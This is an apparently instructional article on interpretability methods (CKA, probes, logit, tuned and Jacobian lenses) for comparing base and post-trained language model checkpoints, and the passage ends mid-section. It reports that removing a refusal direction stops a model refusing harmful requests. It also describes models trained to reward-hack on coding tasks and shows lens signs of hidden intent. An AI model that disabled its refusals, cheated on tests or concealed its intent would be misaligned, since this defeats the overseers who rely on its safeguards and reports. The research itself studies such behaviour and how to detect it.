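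CKA stays at 1 if every state rotates in the same way, which makes it useful for comparing networks with unrelated coordinates but a poor check on the logit lens. Models B and D from the previous section, whose middle states have swapped coordinates, have a CKA of 1 although their lens readings are opposite. Adding the same vector to every state doesn't change CKA either. If fine-tuning added (1, −1, 0, 0) to the state for every prompt in the Paris example, every reading would shift towards Paris and CKA would still be 1. Post-training could plausibly do something similar, for example by making a model more likely to open every reply in the same way.

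The coordinates that vary most also dominate CKA. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 100 across prompts and an unrelated one has a variance of 1. If training scrambled the second completely, CKA would still be 0.9999. In a model like Pythia 12B, where two coordinates dominate the covariance, CKA could miss almost any change in the others.

Orthogonal alignment finds the rotation that brings one checkpoint's states as close as possible to the other's, then measures the remaining distance. Unlike CKA, it gives researchers the rotation, which they can undo, as Zhou did before exchanging layers. When there are far fewer prompts than coordinates, a rotation can bring even unrelated states close together, so researchers must measure the distance on prompts they didn't use to fit the rotation.

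A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as true or false, from a hidden state. Training it on one checkpoint and testing it on the other shows whether the second still encodes that label in the same way. If accuracy falls, the researcher can refit the probe on the second checkpoint. A recovery means that the information is still there in a different form. Good transfer doesn't mean that the states have stayed put, because everything unrelated to the label could have moved. (Whether a tuned lens transfers between checkpoints is a similar question.)

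### Which layers move most

Most of these measurements show the largest drift near the output. Zhao and colleagues compared base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The mean shift was below 1 in most layers and rose above 12 in the last five. Part of that rise may reflect the size of the states, which grows steeply in roughly the last fifth of the layers in both checkpoints. But CKA doesn't depend on overall size, and it also drops near the end.

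Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The hidden states changed most in about the last tenth of the layers. The logit lens also recovered correct answers more often after fine-tuning, mostly in later layers. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the layers had come to encode more about the task. Fine-tuning may instead have put information that was already there into a form the logit lens can decode.

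Drift can peak in late layers even if training acted mainly on earlier ones, because a shift that starts at layer 10 is still there at layer 50 unless something cancels it, and the layers in between can amplify it. Zhao and colleagues found that the attention weights of OLMo 2 13B changed about twice as much in the last layer as in early ones, but late layers were not the best ones to train. With LoRA, training only one middle fifth of OLMo 2 7B's layers gave a score of 37.5% on school maths problems, compared with 28% for training all layers. Training only the top fifth of the 1-billion-parameter model's layers gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for training all of them.

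How much a layer changes is also a poor guide to how much the task depends on it. Li and colleagues estimated which connections mattered most in each fine-tuned model by approximating how the answer's logit would change if activations came from a prompt with the key information masked. The most important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns changed most. The late changes may still matter, because a connection the base model already had can be essential to the task without changing during fine-tuning.

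The drift may also be partly predictable. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) applies CKA to neighbouring layers of a single model before fine-tuning and finds that the layers where the representation changes abruptly are the ones fine-tuning modifies most. If this holds generally, checkpoints will often differ most at layers where a change in the representation's format also affects the lens reading.

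How far hidden states move also depends on the task and the prompts. In *SliceFine* (2025), CKA stayed high after fine-tuning on two paraphrase tasks, but the upper layers drifted more on a sentiment task and a grammar task, especially with higher-rank updates. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares drift, measured as 1 minus CKA, on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In a 3-billion-parameter model, drift was 1.45 to 2.27 times as large on the harmful prompts in layers 20 to 26, while in layers 12 to 16 it was slightly smaller. The ratio was also high in some early layers, but drift there was below 0.035 on both sets, and the paper treats it as noise.

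### Nearly uniform scaling in the weights

Comparing weights does not require choosing prompts. He and Cao found that post-training scales the singular values of weight matrices by a nearly uniform factor, often close to 1. The factor was about 0.90 to 0.91 for every type of matrix in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, 0.996 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.999 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

In models trained on long reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1, the matrix that writes attention's output into the hidden state grew by 36% to 41%, while the other matrices changed in size by at most 5%.

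He and Cao tested whether the exact singular values matter by replacing the fine-tuned models' values with the base model's, multiplied by one rounded factor per matrix type. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 85.1% to 85.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and from 62.9% to 69.5% for the reasoning model. He and Cao describe the performance as nearly identical, which fits the first model better. The models had only 1,024 tokens per answer, so a change in answer length may explain part of the reasoning model's rise.

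Scaling up the whole hidden state by one factor leaves the lens reading unchanged, because the final normalisation cancels the growth. It doesn't cancel growth in attention's contribution alone. Suppose that attention contributed (4, 0) to the state (5, 5) in the original Paris model. Multiplying that contribution by 1.4 changes the state to (6.6, 5) and raises the lens probability of Paris from 73% to 80%, although the contribution's direction stays the same.

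### Truthfulness and refusal

A measure of overall drift can't show whether a particular kind of information has moved. Du and colleagues looked at two kinds, truthfulness and refusal, in Llama-3.1-8B and its SFT and Instruct versions.

The truthfulness direction in each checkpoint was the average hidden state for true statements at layer 12 minus the average for false ones. These directions were very similar in all three checkpoints. Probes built from the base model's directions classified the Instruct model's states with 81% to 99% accuracy on six datasets. This was between 2.3 points worse and 3.8 points better than the Instruct model's own probes. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model's states also flipped its true-or-false answers about as well as adding the Instruct model's own direction.

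The refusal direction came from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in the same way. Here the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of both descendants. Du and colleagues then removed each direction from the Instruct model's states to stop it refusing harmful requests, or added it to make the model refuse harmless ones:

| Direction used on the Instruct model | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
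|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Base model's | 95% | 8% |
| SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct model's own | 1% | 100% |

The base model's direction is still related to refusal, since adding it to the SFT model's states raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its direction may mostly represent the topic of a request rather than a decision to refuse. The method picks the layer and token position where a refusal direction is most effective. If it picked different layers for different checkpoints, part of the low similarity would come from differences between layers.

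Lens readings on refusals are therefore hard to compare. Suppose a harmful request adds (0, 0, 0, 2) to the base model's hidden state and (2, 0, 0, 0) to the fine-tuned model's, and the unembedding row for "Sorry" picks out the first number. "Sorry" would rise in the lens only for the fine-tuned model, and someone might conclude that post-training had taught the model to recognise harm at that layer. But a probe fitted to each checkpoint would separate harmful from harmless requests equally well. Fitting these probes takes little compute and can catch this mistake. If both probes work at the layer where only the fine-tuned model's lens shows a refusal word, training probably didn't add the ability to recognise harm there.

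Readings on true and false statements should be easier to compare, because the checkpoints encode the distinction in nearly the same direction. But when Du and colleagues copied hidden states between checkpoints, copying from the base model into its descendants almost always transferred factual knowledge, while copying in the other direction often failed. So the descendants can still use the base model's encoding, but have apparently added some encoding of their own that the base model can't use.

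### Probes across training stages

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) follows one kind of information through several stages of training. Its prompts assign a task to each of several names, add distracting text, and then ask for one name's task. The paper uses a probe to predict the right task from a hidden state at the last token.

In OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then stayed flat through DPO and reinforcement learning. The model's own errors fell from 194 in 400 trials to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. For this task at least, comparing the SFT model with the final one should be safer than comparing either with the base model. SFT may have created the information the probe detects, or it may only have made existing information easier for a simple probe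 to find.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result in Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, which started from the base model and learned from rewards for coding. Over 2,400 steps, the model's accuracy on prompts with ten names fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while Ravulapalli and Chadha detected no trend in the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint. These results suggest but don't establish that the model kept the information and got worse at using it.

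The evidence for this is thin, though it may be true. The run had only five usable checkpoints, so a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if every step goes in the same direction. With 300 trials per checkpoint, the model's own accuracy fell by only about two standard errors. In another analysis of training on a coding reward, the refitted probes did get worse, from 0.864 to 0.792. A probe fitted only to the base model fell further, to 0.714. So the encoding had changed enough to make the old probe out of date, and some of the information had probably also become harder to find.

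The logit lens resembles a probe that is not refitted after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can leave the unembedding almost unchanged, as in the full-weight run described earlier, so even a lens that uses the checkpoint's own unembedding is nearly the same as before. If the correct word becomes less probable in the middle-layer readings during such a run, the model may have lost the information, or the hidden state may have moved away from the directions the lens reads.

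### Variation between repeated runs

Training has random elements, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights. Two runs with the same data and settings therefore produce different models, and some of the drift from the base model varies between runs.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how far hidden states move during fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that describes each hidden state as a small set of active features. They ran 500 texts through Qwen3-1.7B and recorded pairs of features, one at layer 14 and one at layer 22, that were active together. For each checkpoint, they listed the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distance between two checkpoints is the share of pairs on either list that appear on only one.

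After 29 steps of SFT, the descendants were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model. Runs that differed only in their random seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half as far. The effect of SFT was still clearly larger than the variation between runs, and the same was true in Llama-3.1-8B. DPO was borderline. After the same number of steps, its descendants were 0.032 to 0.036 from the base model and 0.030 to 0.033 from one another. With a light form of reinforcement learning, none of the five descendants was farther from the base model than the descendants were from one another.

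This last result can occur even if reinforcement learning moved every run in a shared direction. For example, if each run moves a state by 3 in that direction and by 4 in a random direction of its own, it ends up 5 from the base model but about 5.7 from any other run. The base model is then closer to each run than the runs are to each other, despite the shared change. Chen and colleagues therefore treat such cases as non-detections.

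The distance between one base model and one fine-tuned version doesn't show how much training runs differ from each other. If that distance is 0.06, a second run of the same training could end up 0.001 from the first or 0.06 from it. Using more prompts can measure the difference between these two models more precisely, but it gives no information about how another run would turn out.

A few reruns give limited certainty that fine-tuning moved the hidden states by more than the variation between runs. If it did not, the base model would be like one more run, and any of the k + 1 checkpoints (k reruns plus the base model) would be equally likely to be the odd one out. Chen and colleagues prove that the chance of all the reruns being farther from the base model than from one another is then at most 1/(k + 1), and that no stronger guarantee is possible without further assumptions, however large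 the gap. Four reruns can therefore only bound this chance at 1 in 5, and reaching the usual 5% level takes 19. Chen and colleagues later ran SFT 20 times, and all 20 models passed this test.

Rebuilding the lists of feature pairs on a different type of GPU also added noise, moving the result by about as much as changing the seed. In the original measurements, DPO appeared to have more effect with more steps, as the number of runs that stood out rose from none to two to all four. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt everything on one type of GPU, the counts became three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim.

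These distances are not logit lens readings, but the same test works for any statistic. A researcher who fine-tunes a model can repeat the run with several seeds, compute the lens difference from the base model each time, and compare it with the differences between the runs. This is rarely possible with public models. For example, the Tülu 3 release, built on Llama-3.1-8B, has one checkpoint each for SFT and DPO, and two that continue from the DPO model with different reinforcement learning algorithms. Chen and colleagues found that the last two shared 90.3% of their feature pairs with each other, and 95.8% and 90.6% with the DPO model. The reinforcement learning stage therefore changed this measure no more than the choice of algorithm did. With only two runs, the test could not have guaranteed a false positive rate below 1 in 3.

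## Tuned lenses: one translator for both checkpoints or one for each

The tuned lens puts a learned correction between a middle layer and the readout. For a single model, this fixes many of the logit lens's errors. To compare two checkpoints, the researcher has to choose whether to fit the correction to one checkpoint, the other or both, and each choice can hide a difference or create one.

### How the correction works

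Belrose and colleagues built the lens by fixing two problems separately. Where the logit lens assumes that the later layers add nothing, the first fix adds a vector b_l, learned separately for each layer l. The second deals with drift across layers. It multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix A_l, which can rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates. The result then goes through the model's ordinary readout:

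TunedLens_l(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The matrix and the vector together are the layer's translator. In the original Paris model, a translator whose matrix leaves the state unchanged and whose vector adds (6, −6) turns the halfway state (1, 7) into the final state (7, 1), so the reading for Paris rises from 27% to 93%. A real translator applies the same matrix and vector to every state at its layer, so it can only approximate what the later layers do.

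Training a translator requires only text and the frozen model, because the target is the model's own final distribution p_L, whether or not its predictions are correct. The researcher adjusts A_l and b_l to reduce KL(p_L || q_l), averaged over tokens, where q_l is the tuned reading. Belrose and colleagues started each translator as the identity, so the tuned lens initially matched the logit lens. Where they could, they used text from the validation set of the model's own pretraining data. They trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens, and a full set of translators took under an hour on eight GPUs. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in all the model families they tested.

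A lens could predict the output well by using information in the hidden state that the model doesn't use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affected the tuned lens's reading. They erased a direction by replacing each hidden state's component along it with the dataset average. They measured how much this changed the lens's reading, and how much erasing the same direction inside the model changed its final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

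They also checked whether the lens and the model changed in the same way. They replaced the part of a state along the ten most influential directions with the same part from another text, then compared the change in the reading with the change in the output. In Pythia 160M, the two changes were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Both checks are good, but they used very small models, and neither compares two checkpoints.

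### The transfer from LLaMA to Vicuna

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested one pair of checkpoints, LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. They used two sets of translators, one trained on each model, both with text from RedPajama, an open replication of LLaMA's training data. They then decoded Vicuna's hidden states with each set, using Vicuna's unembedding both times, and measured the KL divergence from Vicuna's final output.

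On RedPajama text, LLaMA's translators increased the divergence by at most 0.3 bits per byte. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues, the two sets of translators did not perform significantly differently. LLaMA's translators also did much better than the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning barely affects the representations the lens uses, so researchers would seldom need to train a new lens for a fine-tuned model.

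The worst-case error of 0.3 bits per byte is about 1.2 bits per token, since a token of English text averages roughly four bytes. Zhou found an extra convergence gap of 0.762 nats, or 1.1 bits, in instruction-tuned models with tuned lenses. The two figures come from different models and different versions of the KL divergence, so the comparison is rough, but an error this large could matter in a study of effects of that size.

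The dialogue result is also weaker than it looks, because neither set of translators was trained on dialogues and both could have been equally inaccurate on them.

A lens with a low average error can still misread a particular behaviour. Suppose a fine-tuned model refuses a request at one token position in a thousand, and the borrowed translators are wrong by 3 bits at those positions. The average error rises by only 0.003 bits. Errors on unlikely words also add little. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.1% and the lens shows 0.01%, the reading is wrong by a factor of ten, but this adds only about 0.002 bits. Comparisons between checkpoints often concern such positions or words.

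Translators also work when the encoding changes somewhat, which makes the transfer test less sensitive. Belrose and colleagues found that a translator trained on one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss. A translator trained on one checkpoint could likewise work on another even if their encodings really differ.

Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on user-shared conversations, without the preference training and reinforcement learning that many current models go through. The closest later evidence on models with that training comes from Laubrock, who trained probes to detect a text's authorship and moved them between base models and their final checkpoints. At positions inside the text, moving the probes lowered d′, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, by at most 0.15 on average across models at every depth. The largest single drop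 was 0.54, in the top layers of OLMo 2.

Transfer was worse at the last position, where the model forms its answer. In four of the six model families, even probes trained afresh on the final checkpoint did worse there than the base model's own probes, on at least one set of texts. Laubrock concludes that post-training reorganised the information at this position and, in some models, degraded it. This weighs against borrowing a translator from another checkpoint, because researchers usually read a lens at the last position.

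Changing the prompt can cause a similar failure even when the weights stay the same. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe trained on states from one prompt scored 0.77 to 0.83 on that prompt, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.16 to 0.73 after the prompt was adapted. Padding of the same length lowered the scores by a similar amount. So if someone trains a lens on a base model with web text, then uses it on a fine-tuned descendant with chat-formatted prompts, a bad reading could come from the new weights or the new format.

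### Three ways to fit the lenses

The most common solution is probably to fit a lens to each checkpoint. For example, *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) used separate tuned lenses for Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each reading then estimates what that checkpoint will predict, given its state at the layer being read.

Fitting a separate tuned lens to each version can hide a real change in the hidden state. In the Paris model, the halfway state is (1, 7) in the base version and (5, 5) in the fine-tuned version, and both versions end at (7, 1). The logit lens gives Paris 27% in the base version's halfway state and 73% in the fine-tuned version's. A translator fitted to the base version adds (6, −6), and one fitted to the fine-tuned version adds (2, −4), so both halfway states become (7, 1) and both readings are 93%.

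This result is right for asking where each state leads, but wrong for asking whether training changed the first half of the model. Separate lenses also correctly remove the difference between models B and D, which had swapped coordinates in the middle but identical outputs. Separate probes behave the same way. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained separate probes on the SFT and final checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to detect the carries in addition problems. The probes had very similar accuracy on both checkpoints, so the information was available in both models, but the models could still have encoded it differently.

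Separate lenses can show a false change at earlier layers when fine-tuning has changed only later ones. Suppose again that fine-tuning changes only the last layers and raises the final probability of Paris from 93% to 99%. The descendant's translator learns to predict 99%, so the tuned reading at half depth rises by 6 points even though the halfway states are identical. Someone using this plot to find the changed layers would look too early in the model.

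Using the base model's lens on both checkpoints avoids this problem. Identical states get identical readings, whatever happens in later layers, provided that the readout is also the base model's. (Belrose and colleagues kept Vicuna's unembedding, which lets a change in the readout back in.)

However, the base lens can make a new encoding look like new information. It would give opposite readings for B and D. It also gives Paris 95% for the fine-tuned state (5, 5), slightly more than the fine-tuned model's final 93%, because it adds a correction that fine-tuning has made unnecessary.

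The base lens can also miss a real change. If fine-tuning teaches the model to encode refusal in a direction that the base model hardly used for prediction, the base translator probably won't have learned to map that direction to "Sorry". The reading may then stay flat even when the fine-tuned model's activations already encode refusal.

The remaining design is to fit one lens to pooled hidden states from both checkpoints, using each model's own final distribution as the target. This favors neither checkpoint, but when the same hidden state leads to different outputs in the two models, the lens averages them. If a halfway state leads to 93% in one model and 99% in the other, the best single reading is 96% for both. That correctly shows no difference at half depth, but it matches neither model's output. With B and D, if each token is equally often the right answer, the best single reading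 is 50% on every input, so the two models agree only because the lens has lost the information in both.

A pooled lens's readings can also reflect changes that fine-tuning made in later layers. Fine-tuning may shift all of the descendant's hidden states by a similar vector, which effectively marks them as coming from that checkpoint. The translator can turn this shift into extra probability for the words that the descendant tends to produce, even if that tendency comes from the last layers.

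### Four readings instead of two

A researcher who has fitted a lens to each checkpoint can apply both lenses to both sets of hidden states. This takes almost no extra computation and gives four readings. The table below uses invented numbers for the margin of "Sorry" over "Sure" at one middle layer, on a harmful request.

| | Base lens | Descendant's lens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's states | −3.0 | −1.0 |
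| Descendant's states | −2.5 | 2.0 |

With its own lens for each checkpoint, the margin rises by 5.0, from −3.0 to 2.0. The base lens shows a rise of only 0.5 and the descendant's lens a rise of 3.0. These would be three quite different findings about the same layer. Some simpler cases, also invented, help to interpret them:

| What fine-tuning changed | Base lens, base states | Base lens, descendant's states | Descendant's lens, base states | Descendant's lens, descendant's states |
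|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the later layers | −3 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the information in the middle state | −3 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Only the coordinates of the middle state, with later layers adjusted to match | −3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Separate lenses use the first and last columns of numbers. They show a rise of 5 both when only the later layers changed and when only the information changed, so they can't distinguish these cases. The base lens uses the first two columns. It correctly shows no change when only the later layers changed, but it shows a rise of 5 for new information and 6 for new coordinates, which could easily be confused. All four readings together distinguish the three cases.

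In the mixed example, 0.5 of the total 5.0 is a change in the states that the base lens can detect. Another 2.0 appears when the descendant's lens replaces the base lens on the base model's states. The hidden states are the same in both readings, so this part comes from changes after the middle layer. The last 2.5 appears only with the descendant's lens on the descendant's own states. The model may have learned to write something new that its later layers now use, or it may have moved old information to a new place. The table doesn't distinguish between these two cases, but a probe for harmful requests, refitted to each checkpoint, would help.

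The two mixed cells are also the least reliable, because each lens is applied to states of a kind it was not trained on. A sensible check is to fit a second lens to the same checkpoint with different text. If two lenses for one model differ by 1.0 on this margin, the 0.5 is too small to interpret. The lenses for both checkpoints should also be trained on the same text for the same number of steps, or a difference in fit could look like an effect of post-training.

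### Answers that appear too early

Whichever checkpoint a tuned lens is fitted to, its translator learns to predict the final answer, so it may show this answer at a layer where the model hasn't computed it yet. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the matrix A_l has about 16.8 million entries, which is enough to learn many shortcuts. If a state encodes "capital" and "France", the translator might learn to output "Paris" directly, even though the model doesn't retrieve the name until ten layers later.

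Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, chose the plain logit lens for this reason. They wanted to know whether Llama-2 models pass through English when they work in other languages. In one task, the model had to translate words such as the French "fleur" into Chinese, after four examples. They measured the lens probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent, "flower", at each layer. In the first half of the layers, neither word had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply and declined, and the Chinese word overtook it, rising steeply in the last five layers. A tuned lens would have learned to map the English-like middle states to the final Chinese word, so its training would "optimize away", in their words, the English signal they were looking for.

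A comparison between checkpoints can lose a signal in the same way. If a fine-tuned model promotes an offensive word in its middle layers and suppresses it in its last layers, a lens fitted to that model learns to leave the word out. A lens fitted to the base model, which never suppressed the word, would probably still show it. The base lens or the plain lens is therefore safer for detecting this kind of suppression.

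Belrose and colleagues partly answer the objection. The translator is trained to match the model's own output, so learning facts that aren't reflected in that output wouldn't reduce its training loss. A probe trained on correct answers, by contrast, might learn to solve the task by itself. But training on the model's output limits only which answers can appear, not how early they appear.

The causal tests don't settle the timing either. If a lens turns "France" into "Paris" too soon, erasing the "France" direction would change both the lens reading and the model's output, and the test would count this as agreement. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* describes tuned lenses and probes as measures of the information available at a layer, which don't identify the computation that the model's own output step uses.

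Some results show that a tuned lens doesn't just copy the final answer into every layer's reading. Belrose and colleagues gave three models, BLOOM 560M and two sizes of GPT-Neo, prompts in which the worked examples had wrong labels. The accuracy of the tuned readings peaked at around 40% to 45% of the depth and then fell to chance at the last layer, so the middle layers gave right answers that were lost by the final output. However, the translators were trained on general text, where such misleading prompts are rare. With enough of them in the training set, the lens might have learned to show the wrong answers earlier. How much a tuned lens hides differences between the middle layers and the final output therefore depends on its training text as well as on the method.

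Tuning the lens may not reveal early-layer differences between two checkpoints if the readings from both mostly repeat the input tokens. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained tuned lenses on Mamba, a recurrent language model that uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them. In Mamba's earliest layers, even the tuned lens mostly returned the input tokens.

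A reading closer to the final output is not always more informative about the state. *LatentLens* (2026) fitted tuned lenses at the positions where four language models receive parts of an image. Compared with the logit lens, the share of readings that made sense rose by 1.8 percentage points for one model and fell for the other three.

Whether any of this changes a conclusion may depend on the statistic. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (*Surrogate Fidelity*, 2026) studied how far different models agree about which parts of a prompt matter. They removed one sentence at a time from true-or-false reading questions and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false" at each layer. With the logit lens, agreement among five instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models was close to zero for about the first 55% of the depth, then rose sharply. They repeated the analysis with tuned lenses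 on 100 held-out prompts and found no sign that the choice of lens had much effect. They call the check exploratory because it used one random seed, only some of the layers, and a different training budget for each model.

Their measure of agreement also misses many of the errors discussed here. It is a squared correlation, which stays the same if a lens adds 3 to every log-odds value or doubles them all. Zhou's convergence gap does depend on the size of the readings, and the choice of lens nearly doubled the difference in that gap between base and instruction-tuned models.

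## The Jacobian lens applied to base and post-trained models

The Jacobian lens also puts a matrix between a middle layer and the readout, but the matrix comes from the model's later layers and needs no training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the lens and used it to compare several sets of checkpoints. In the paper's tests, it mostly avoids the tuned lens's tendency to show the final answer too early. Comparing two checkpoints still requires choosing between one lens for both and one for each, because fine-tuning can change the later layers that determine the matrix.

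### How the lens works

Changing the hidden state at one layer and token position also changes the final-layer state at that position and, through attention, at later positions. If the change is small enough, doubling it doubles the effect, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes that effect. Each entry is how much one number in a final-layer state changes per unit of change in one number in the earlier state.

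Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to pretraining data:

J_l = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t)

Here t is the position of the earlier state and t′ is the same position or any later one. They multiply a hidden state by J_l and apply the ordinary readout:

JacobianLens_l(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

With the identity matrix in place of J_l, this is the logit lens. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they took derivatives of the second-to-last layer's state, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.)

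The top words in a reading are those that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average over many contexts. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) shows why the average matters with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Partway through the layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer, 8. The spider direction leads the model to say "8" on this prompt, but across ordinary text it more often leads to "spider", so the averaged matrix maps it to that word. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

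Like a tuned lens, the Jacobian lens can undo a change of coordinates. Models B and D have the same outputs, but D swaps the two numbers in its middle state, and its last layer swaps them back. B's last layer doubles the state, so its Jacobian does too. D's Jacobian doubles and swaps, so it turns the state (0, 1) into (2, 0), which is D's real output. If we read each model with its own Jacobian matrix, both readings give the first token a probability of 88%.

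The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens differ when the later layers add something that doesn't depend on the state, because the derivative of a constant is zero. If the later layers of the Paris model add (6, −6) to every state, the Jacobian is the identity matrix, and the Jacobian lens gives Paris 27% at half depth, as the logit lens does. A tuned lens gives 93%, which predicts the output better, but the 27% better describes what the halfway state itself contributes.

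The same difference appears in Claude. On a question that required identifying Mars and then its colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onward. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate words, the Jacobian lens recovered those words more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens, although it was only modestly better than the logit lens on two of the sets. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see the intermediate steps.

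In about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, none of the lenses gave meaningful readings. The tuned lens still predicted the output best there, but almost entirely because of its learned vector, which is the same for every input. If two checkpoints have separate tuned lenses, a difference between their readings in such early layers may therefore come from the learned vectors rather than the checkpoints' hidden states.

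The Jacobian lens doesn't work well on every model. On GPT-2 small, it ranks the model's own next token lower than the logit lens does at all eleven layers tested, whether the average covers 30 or 150 pieces of text. On GPT-2 medium, it does better than the logit lens at only one layer of 23, by a negligible margin. This isn't surprising, because the Jacobian lens also predicts Claude's next token badly. But on GPT-2 it is also worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which is more concerning because the average includes effects on later positions. GPT-2 is small and old, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. The Jacobian lens has given sensible readings on much larger open models, such as Qwen 3.6 27B. Anyone comparing two checkpoints should still check that it recovers known intermediate words in both.

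### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model

Gurnee and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model on prompts that both models answered similarly. In one prompt, a user mentions having taken either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one, and says that the pain is gone. The researchers read both models at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything, at 58% of the depth. The post-trained model's top words included "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the lower dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. The base model's top words included "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

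To test for such reactions more systematically, they wrote three small sets of prompts and chose words for the reaction they expected to each. At every token, they took the median rank of the reaction words over the layers between roughly 38% and 92% of the depth, where readings made the most sense. They then recorded the best rank separately for the user's message and the reply.

In nine prompts, the user mentioned a bereavement while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. The reaction words "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy" were at the top in both models during the reply, but during the user's message they ranked higher in the post-trained model than in the base model. The pattern was the same for ten prompts about hazards and for seven in which the user asked the model to choose something and not reveal it yet.

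Gurnee and colleagues suggest that post-training frees up the positions in the user's message. A base model has to predict what the user will write next, but an assistant doesn't, so it can use those positions to prepare its reply. This seems plausible, but the sets are small and consist of prompts likely to provoke the reactions, so they can't show how often the difference occurs in ordinary conversations.

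Three more experiments looked for signs that the post-trained model monitors itself. In the first, Sonnet 4.5 either played one of 40 characters or continued a transcript in which the assistant had drifted out of its usual character. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the token that starts the assistant's turn. They didn't when the model was playing itself, and they never did in the base model on the same transcripts.

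In the second, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to choose between two outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, then began its answer for it with the option it had previously rejected. After this forced choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the model's reading, much more strongly than in the base model's. The written answers showed almost no sign of an objection, and in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected.

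The third experiment produced the largest reported difference between the two models. Each model had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Across 40 things, both models copied the sentence perfectly, and the forbidden word reached the top five at some copied token in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93% of the post-trained model's trials and 17% of the base model's, and "damn" did so in 82% and 30%. These words never appeared in either model when the instruction was to think about the thing.

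Words such as "fail" could be a sign that post-training taught Claude to notice its own lapses, but Gurnee and colleagues caution that they could also be a response to the instruction itself. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because suppression almost never succeeded. The case for self-monitoring would be stronger if "fail" appeared only in trials where the forbidden word did too, but there were hardly any trials without the forbidden word to compare.

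### Models with planted behaviour

The paper also applies the lens to models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned reward hacking, meaning that it got high scores on coding tasks by cheating. Gurnee and colleagues compared four checkpoints:

- a baseline with ordinary supervised training
- a model fine-tuned on synthetic documents describing specific ways to cheat
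- the same model after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, during which it learned to cheat
- the model after further safety training, which fixed its behaviour in chat-like tests but not in agentic coding tasks

They gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding requests and made its reply begin with "I". At that token, they counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared in the top ten across the middle layers. These words almost never appeared in the baseline. The count was already substantial after training on the synthetic documents, rose after reinforcement learning and fell partway after safety training. On a request for a function that checks credit card numbers, the top words included "code", "request" and "prompt" for the baseline, and "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" for the other three checkpoints.

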